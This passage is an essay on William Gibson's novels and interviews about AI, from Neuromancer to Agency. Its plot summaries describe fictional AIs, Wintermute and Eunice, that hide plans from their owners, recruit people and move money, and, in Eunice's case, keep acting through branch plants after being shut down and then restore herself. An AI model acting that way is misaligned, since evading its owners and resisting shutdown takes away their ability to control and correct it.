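*Count Zero* takes place seven years later. Beings in the form of Haitian voodoo gods inhabit the matrix, and Gibson hints that they are pieces of the merged mind. They have taught a scientist how to make a new kind of chip and had him alter his daughter's brain so that she can enter the matrix without a deck. They also kill a billionaire who threatens them. In *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, one of them explains that the single mind broke apart after it met the other mind from Centauri. The pieces intervene in human lives for their own purposes, though they do not conquer anyone, and most people don't know they exist.

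### What the novel missed

According to Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* (2026), the genre has an "abysmal record" of accurate prediction, and *Neuromancer* also failed to predict how AI would arrive. Nobody in the novel trains an AI on data or sells one to the public. Case tells Molly that AIs are rare and that hackers take little interest in them. Today, more than a billion people use AI, many of them daily.

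Yu scored works of science fiction on how well they foresaw the way companies built AI, what it could do and how people would use it. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), about people who spend years raising and teaching digital creatures that a company sells as companions, came first with 65 points out of 100. *Neuromancer* is not in the top five, and it would do badly on many of Yu's criteria, such as training data, learning from human feedback and the business of selling AI. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) did foresee learning from human feedback. Its computer learns what is funny by having two people grade its jokes, which is close to how companies now use human ratings to train their models.

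Gibson's novel would do better on Yu's criterion for agents and tools, which covers AI that operates other systems. Anna McFarlane's chapter "AI and Cyberpunk Networks", in the collection *AI Narratives* (2020), approaches cyberpunk's AIs through the networks they belong to. This suits Wintermute well, because it acts mostly through phones, locks, drones, companies and hired people. An AI agent in 2026 also depends on the accounts and equipment it can reach, and its operators can limit it by restricting that access.

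Case's Hosaka, an expensive desktop computer, is the closest thing in the novel to the AI most people use today. It answers spoken questions, condenses a mass of documents about Corto into a summary with gaps, traces the owners of a Frankfurt company and warns Case when somebody may be listening to his call. Gibson treats it as office equipment, and no one in the book suggests registering it with Turing.

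## What Gibson has said about AI since 1984

Gibson has spoken publicly about AI for about forty years, rarely at length and usually to promote a book. He says little about how to build an intelligent machine and more about what people want from one. His idea of such a machine has changed a good deal over that time.

### Memory and longing

In a 1980s interview with the critic Larry McCaffery, Gibson said the computers in his books were simply a metaphor for human memory. He was interested in how memory makes people who they are, and in how easily they revise it. When he could finally afford a computer, he was disappointed to find that it had a drive that whirred like an old record player. He had expected something crystalline, and he said his ignorance had let him romanticize the machines.

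The metaphor fits much of *Neuromancer*, especially the Flatline and Armitage, but fits Wintermute less well. It also doesn't show whether Gibson thought anyone could or should make something like Wintermute.

He described another starting point in an interview published in 2011. Bruce Springsteen's album *Darkness on the Edge of Town* had made him wonder what would happen if its beaten-down hero were a computer hacker, and if the mechanic beside him were "a robot or a brain in a bottle" with the same emotions. He also said that his only image for total artificial intelligence, or total artificial reality, came from "The Aleph", a Jorge Luis Borges story about a point in space from which a person can see everything, though Borges never explains how it works. Gibson borrowed the name for a device in *Mona Lisa Overdrive*.

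In his novel *Idoru* (1996), a human rock singer wants to marry Rei Toei, an AI and Japanese pop star who exists only as software and a hologram. One of the people behind her calls her design an "architecture of articulated longing", made from her audience's desires.

### Google instead of a genie

By 2010 Gibson had decided that science fiction had expected the wrong kind of AI. In *Google's Earth* (2010), published in the New York Times, he responded to a remark by Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, that most people want Google to tell them what to do next rather than answer their questions. Gibson agreed, with qualifications. He wrote that people would like advice from a genie, a separate being they own or have the use of, like HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thought that if they were looking for dinner and their genie suggested a film, they would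 probably go, but that the same suggestion from Google would annoy them.

Gibson objects that Google does not belong to its users, though they add a little to it with every search and are not paid. He describes it as "a sort of coral reef of human minds and their products". He rejects the usual comparison with the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate, because Google's users both watch and are watched. He calls them citizens without rights in a state that crosses national borders, while in *Neuromancer* the AI has limited citizenship.

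Gibson is a little unfair to his own novel in the essay. Wintermute starts out in a mainframe in Berne, but the merged mind tells Case that it is the whole matrix, so it hardly fits the image of a genie in a bottle. That image has also become more apt since 2010, because a chatbot talks to one person at a time in a fairly consistent voice, and plenty of people take its advice about dinner. But Gibson's account of Google still applies to how a chatbot is made, because a company has trained it on the writing of millions of people, most of whom the company neither asked nor paid.

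In the same essay, Gibson comes closest to a statement on regulation. He writes that science fiction seldom imagined that new technologies "would leave legislation in the dust", and that lawmakers can only scramble to catch up while companies like Google build the future. His example is another of Schmidt's ideas, that young people might need to change their names as adults to escape what they had put online. Gibson jokingly proposes that Google give every child a temporary "training wheels" identity. He adds that people who dropped theirs would need a fake adolescence for their résumés, which would create jobs for novelists.

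He returned to the subject in 2011, saying that nobody legislates technologies into existence. He said that after the Second World War people assumed they were steering technology, but that now they are more likely to feel it is driving them.

*Neuromancer* is an exception to Gibson's rule that law comes too late, since its treaties and police are in place before Wintermute gets out. But Gibson was describing how law usually works and did not recommend anything. Someone who thinks law always comes too late could argue for acting early or for giving up.

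In the 2011 interview he was also cheerful about what might replace people. He said that humanity's great project was "prosthetic memory", or storing knowledge outside human heads, and that this memory had a good chance of outliving the species. He imagined some descendant of it meeting aliens and showing them a PowerPoint about its ancestors, who were "made out of meat". This is the old metaphor again, except that computers now really do hold the memories. Gibson told it as a joke, whereas people who work on AI risk mostly want to prevent a future in which machines carry on without humans.

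### *Agency* and Eunice

Gibson made his most direct comments on AI while publicizing his novel *Agency*, which came out in January 2020. He first saw it as a kind of *Thelma and Louise* story, according to Connecticut Public's *William Gibson Says Today's Internet Is Nothing Like What He Envisioned*, a report from the American radio network NPR. In the novel, a San Francisco start-up hires Verity Jane, an "app whisperer", to test a pair of glasses containing a powerful new AI called Eunice, and she runs off with them. The start-up talks about Eunice as a future product, a digital double that could stand in for busy people online.

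Eunice's name comes from UNISS, short for Untethered Noetic Irregular Support System, and the software grew out of military research. "Noetic" means to do with the mind, and "irregular" suggests irregular warfare, so her makers presumably wanted a companion for small units cut off from headquarters. Gibson reveals this gradually and never gives a technical account of how she was made. When Verity first puts on the glasses, Eunice knows little about her own past but can already recognise faces and spot surveillance.

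She soon finds money, hires people around the Bay Area and hides her plans from her owners. She leaves much of this work to parts of herself that she calls branch plants, which act on their own. When her owners shut her down, the branch plants carry on, and they later recombine to restore her. People in a future London, who can send data to Verity's world but cannot travel there, hope the AI will help prevent a nuclear war.

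Like Eunice, Wintermute recruits strangers, moves money and works behind its owners' backs. But it has to borrow faces from Case's memory to talk, while Eunice has a voice and a sense of humour from the start and quickly makes a friend. In 1984 Gibson gave one AI the power to act and another a stable personality. Eunice has both without a merger. No Turing Police pursue her, only a company that wants control of its property. Gibson spends little time on why a capable military program turns out to be kind, which is probably what an AI safety researcher would most want to know.

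### What a truly intelligent AI might need

In a Time magazine interview, *Sci-Fi Novelist William Gibson on the Invention of the Term "Cyberspace"*, Kluger (2020) asked Gibson whether he expected a world partly populated by AIs like Eunice. Gibson was not sure and said that even people who know a lot about AI are divided. He passed on a suggestion that a sentient AI is more likely to be a heavily modified human consciousness that has a living body and all the capacities of the system, and "is no longer human". He then said that his Eunice-like characters were "really a longing for a better Siri or Alexa".

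He told NPR something similar, saying he increasingly met people who thought the real change might come from an uploaded consciousness (a mind copied into a computer) that engineers would strengthen with the sort of AI that already existed. Connecticut Public presents this as Gibson's own belief, but both times he credited the idea to others. The NPR version also depends on copying a mind, which nobody can do, while the first version keeps the living body.

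Either version reverses the ranking in *Neuromancer*, where a recorded person such as the Flatline ranks below an AI. By 2020 Gibson was taking seriously the idea that the most powerful AI might start from a person.

AI has not developed this way so far. Companies made today's chatbots by training networks from scratch, largely on human writing, without uploading a human mind. These chatbots show that a machine can become very capable without one. But Gibson was talking to Kluger about sentience, and nobody knows whether these systems feel anything.

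### Semi-singularities and the climate

While promoting *Agency*, Gibson also called belief in the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outruns human understanding, a quasi-religious movement. His suspicion of such movements may be much older. In 1967 he lived in Toronto among young people who thought everything would change "in some Rapture-like way", and he was already interested in popular delusions. His comparison may well be fair to some believers, but their devotion does not weaken Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

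Gibson has used the idea in his own fiction and called his versions "semi-singularities". The end of *Neuromancer* could count as one, since a mind beyond human understanding appears but Case goes back to work. *All Tomorrow's Parties* (1999) ends with Rei Toei gaining a great many bodies, as machines that copy objects over a network produce her in convenience stores around the world.

When Kluger asked which of his books he would rewrite, Gibson chose that ending. He said he could have done more with the emergence of the singularity, and that what he wrote amounted to "and it happens". He wished he had taken a two-month break and then gone over the last 30 pages again. It is hard to see what he would have added, because a writer can't describe much of something he says is beyond human understanding.

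He also ranked climate change above errant robots as a danger, and *Agency* reflects this. In its future, set in 2136, about 80 percent of the population has died. According to the NPR report, climate change alone was the cause, but in the novels the disaster, called the jackpot, combines climate change, disease, failed harvests and other troubles, but no robot uprising. Gibson made this comparison before ChatGPT existed, and he may see the two dangers differently now.

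### Since the arrival of chatbots

Gibson has not become a prominent voice in the arguments about AI that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He posted for years on Twitter, now X, as @GreatDismal, and has since used Bluesky, so he may well have made passing remarks about chatbots. But he has no well-known essay or interview on generative AI comparable to his essay on Google. He has said little about regulation, or about alignment, which is the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend.

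Publicity for the Apple TV series has added almost nothing on these subjects. GamesRadar's *Upcoming sci-fi show based on the legendary novel that inspired The Matrix* quotes Gibson's Bluesky post announcing the start of production: "I imagined the Chatsubo in 1984. 41 years later, I opened its door." The post, which refers to the bar in Chiba where the novel begins, does not mention AI.

Showrunner JD Dillard told Wired, as Carter reports, that Gibson talked him and his fellow showrunner, Graham Roland, through the whole book, including what Gibson had struggled with at the time and what he had wanted to do but couldn't. The series also expands on Wintermute's origins. Carter lists this among the liberties the show takes to fulfil its creators' dreams, and Gibson is only one of those creators, so it isn't necessarily his latest thinking about AI, though some viewers will probably take it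 that way.

The novel also doesn't reliably show what Gibson thinks of AI regulation. The Turing Police lose, but their agent Michele makes the best argument in the book. Gibson said in 2011 that he does not form theories and then write stories to illustrate them, and that he ends up with "an artifact and not a theory".

### Whether he predicts anything

Gibson has denied for decades that science fiction predicts the future. In 2011 he called the genre's record "quite shabby" and said that a novel about an imaginary future is necessarily about the moment when its author writes it. He told Kluger that, besides leaving mobile phones out of *Neuromancer*, he had been unable to imagine the collapse of the Soviet Union. He told NPR that the novel's cyberspace is nothing like the internet, which consists mostly of "utterly banal and silly stuff".

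*Agency* was a more painful example. He had set the story in 2017 and assumed that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. The morning after the vote, he realised that the 2017 he had imagined would not happen, and he thought he would have to abandon the book. He saved it by adding the future world of 2136, whose inhabitants create an alternate past in which Clinton won.

There is a good case against taking his denial at face value, most of it from Gibson himself. Before he wrote *Neuromancer*, he saw an Apple poster at a bus stop showing a computer not much bigger than a modern laptop. He remembers thinking that everyone was going to have one, that everyone would want to live inside them, and that the space behind all the screens would be one universe. These were fairly good predictions. After the novel came out, computer people told him, wrongly, that there would never be enough bandwidth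 for any of it. He barely knew what bandwidth was, but he wondered how they could be so sure.

In his early fiction, Gibson would invent an object and then work out what sort of culture had produced it. He had done something similar as a boy in Wytheville, when he might see a picture of a British sports car and infer a whole life in England from it. He is especially interested in what people do with a technology once they have it. He said in 2011 that the inventors of the pager never imagined it would change drug dealing so much that cities would take out pay phones. His best-known line on the subject, "the street finds its own uses for things", is from "Burning Chrome". With this approach he is guessing how people will behave, even if he gets the equipment and the dates wrong.

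Gibson's denial that he predicts the future is also convenient, because it protects him from blame for wrong predictions. His admirers will still credit him with predicting the internet.

Readers who credit Gibson with predicting the future tend to count what Neuromancer got right and overlook its surviving Soviet Union. Some of the successful predictions may also reflect his influence more than his foresight, since many people who worked on the internet and virtual reality had read him. Gibson said in 2011 that very little of what he had made up about cyberspace had lasted, apart from the word.

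Gibson has fewer correct predictions about AI to explain away. Nothing in these interviews and essays describes a program that learns to write by reading what people have written, and the uploaded minds he mentioned in 2020 have not appeared. His offhand remark to Kluger about wanting a better Siri or Alexa has held up better, though he did not offer it as a forecast. Within three years, OpenAI had released one, and millions of people were using it.
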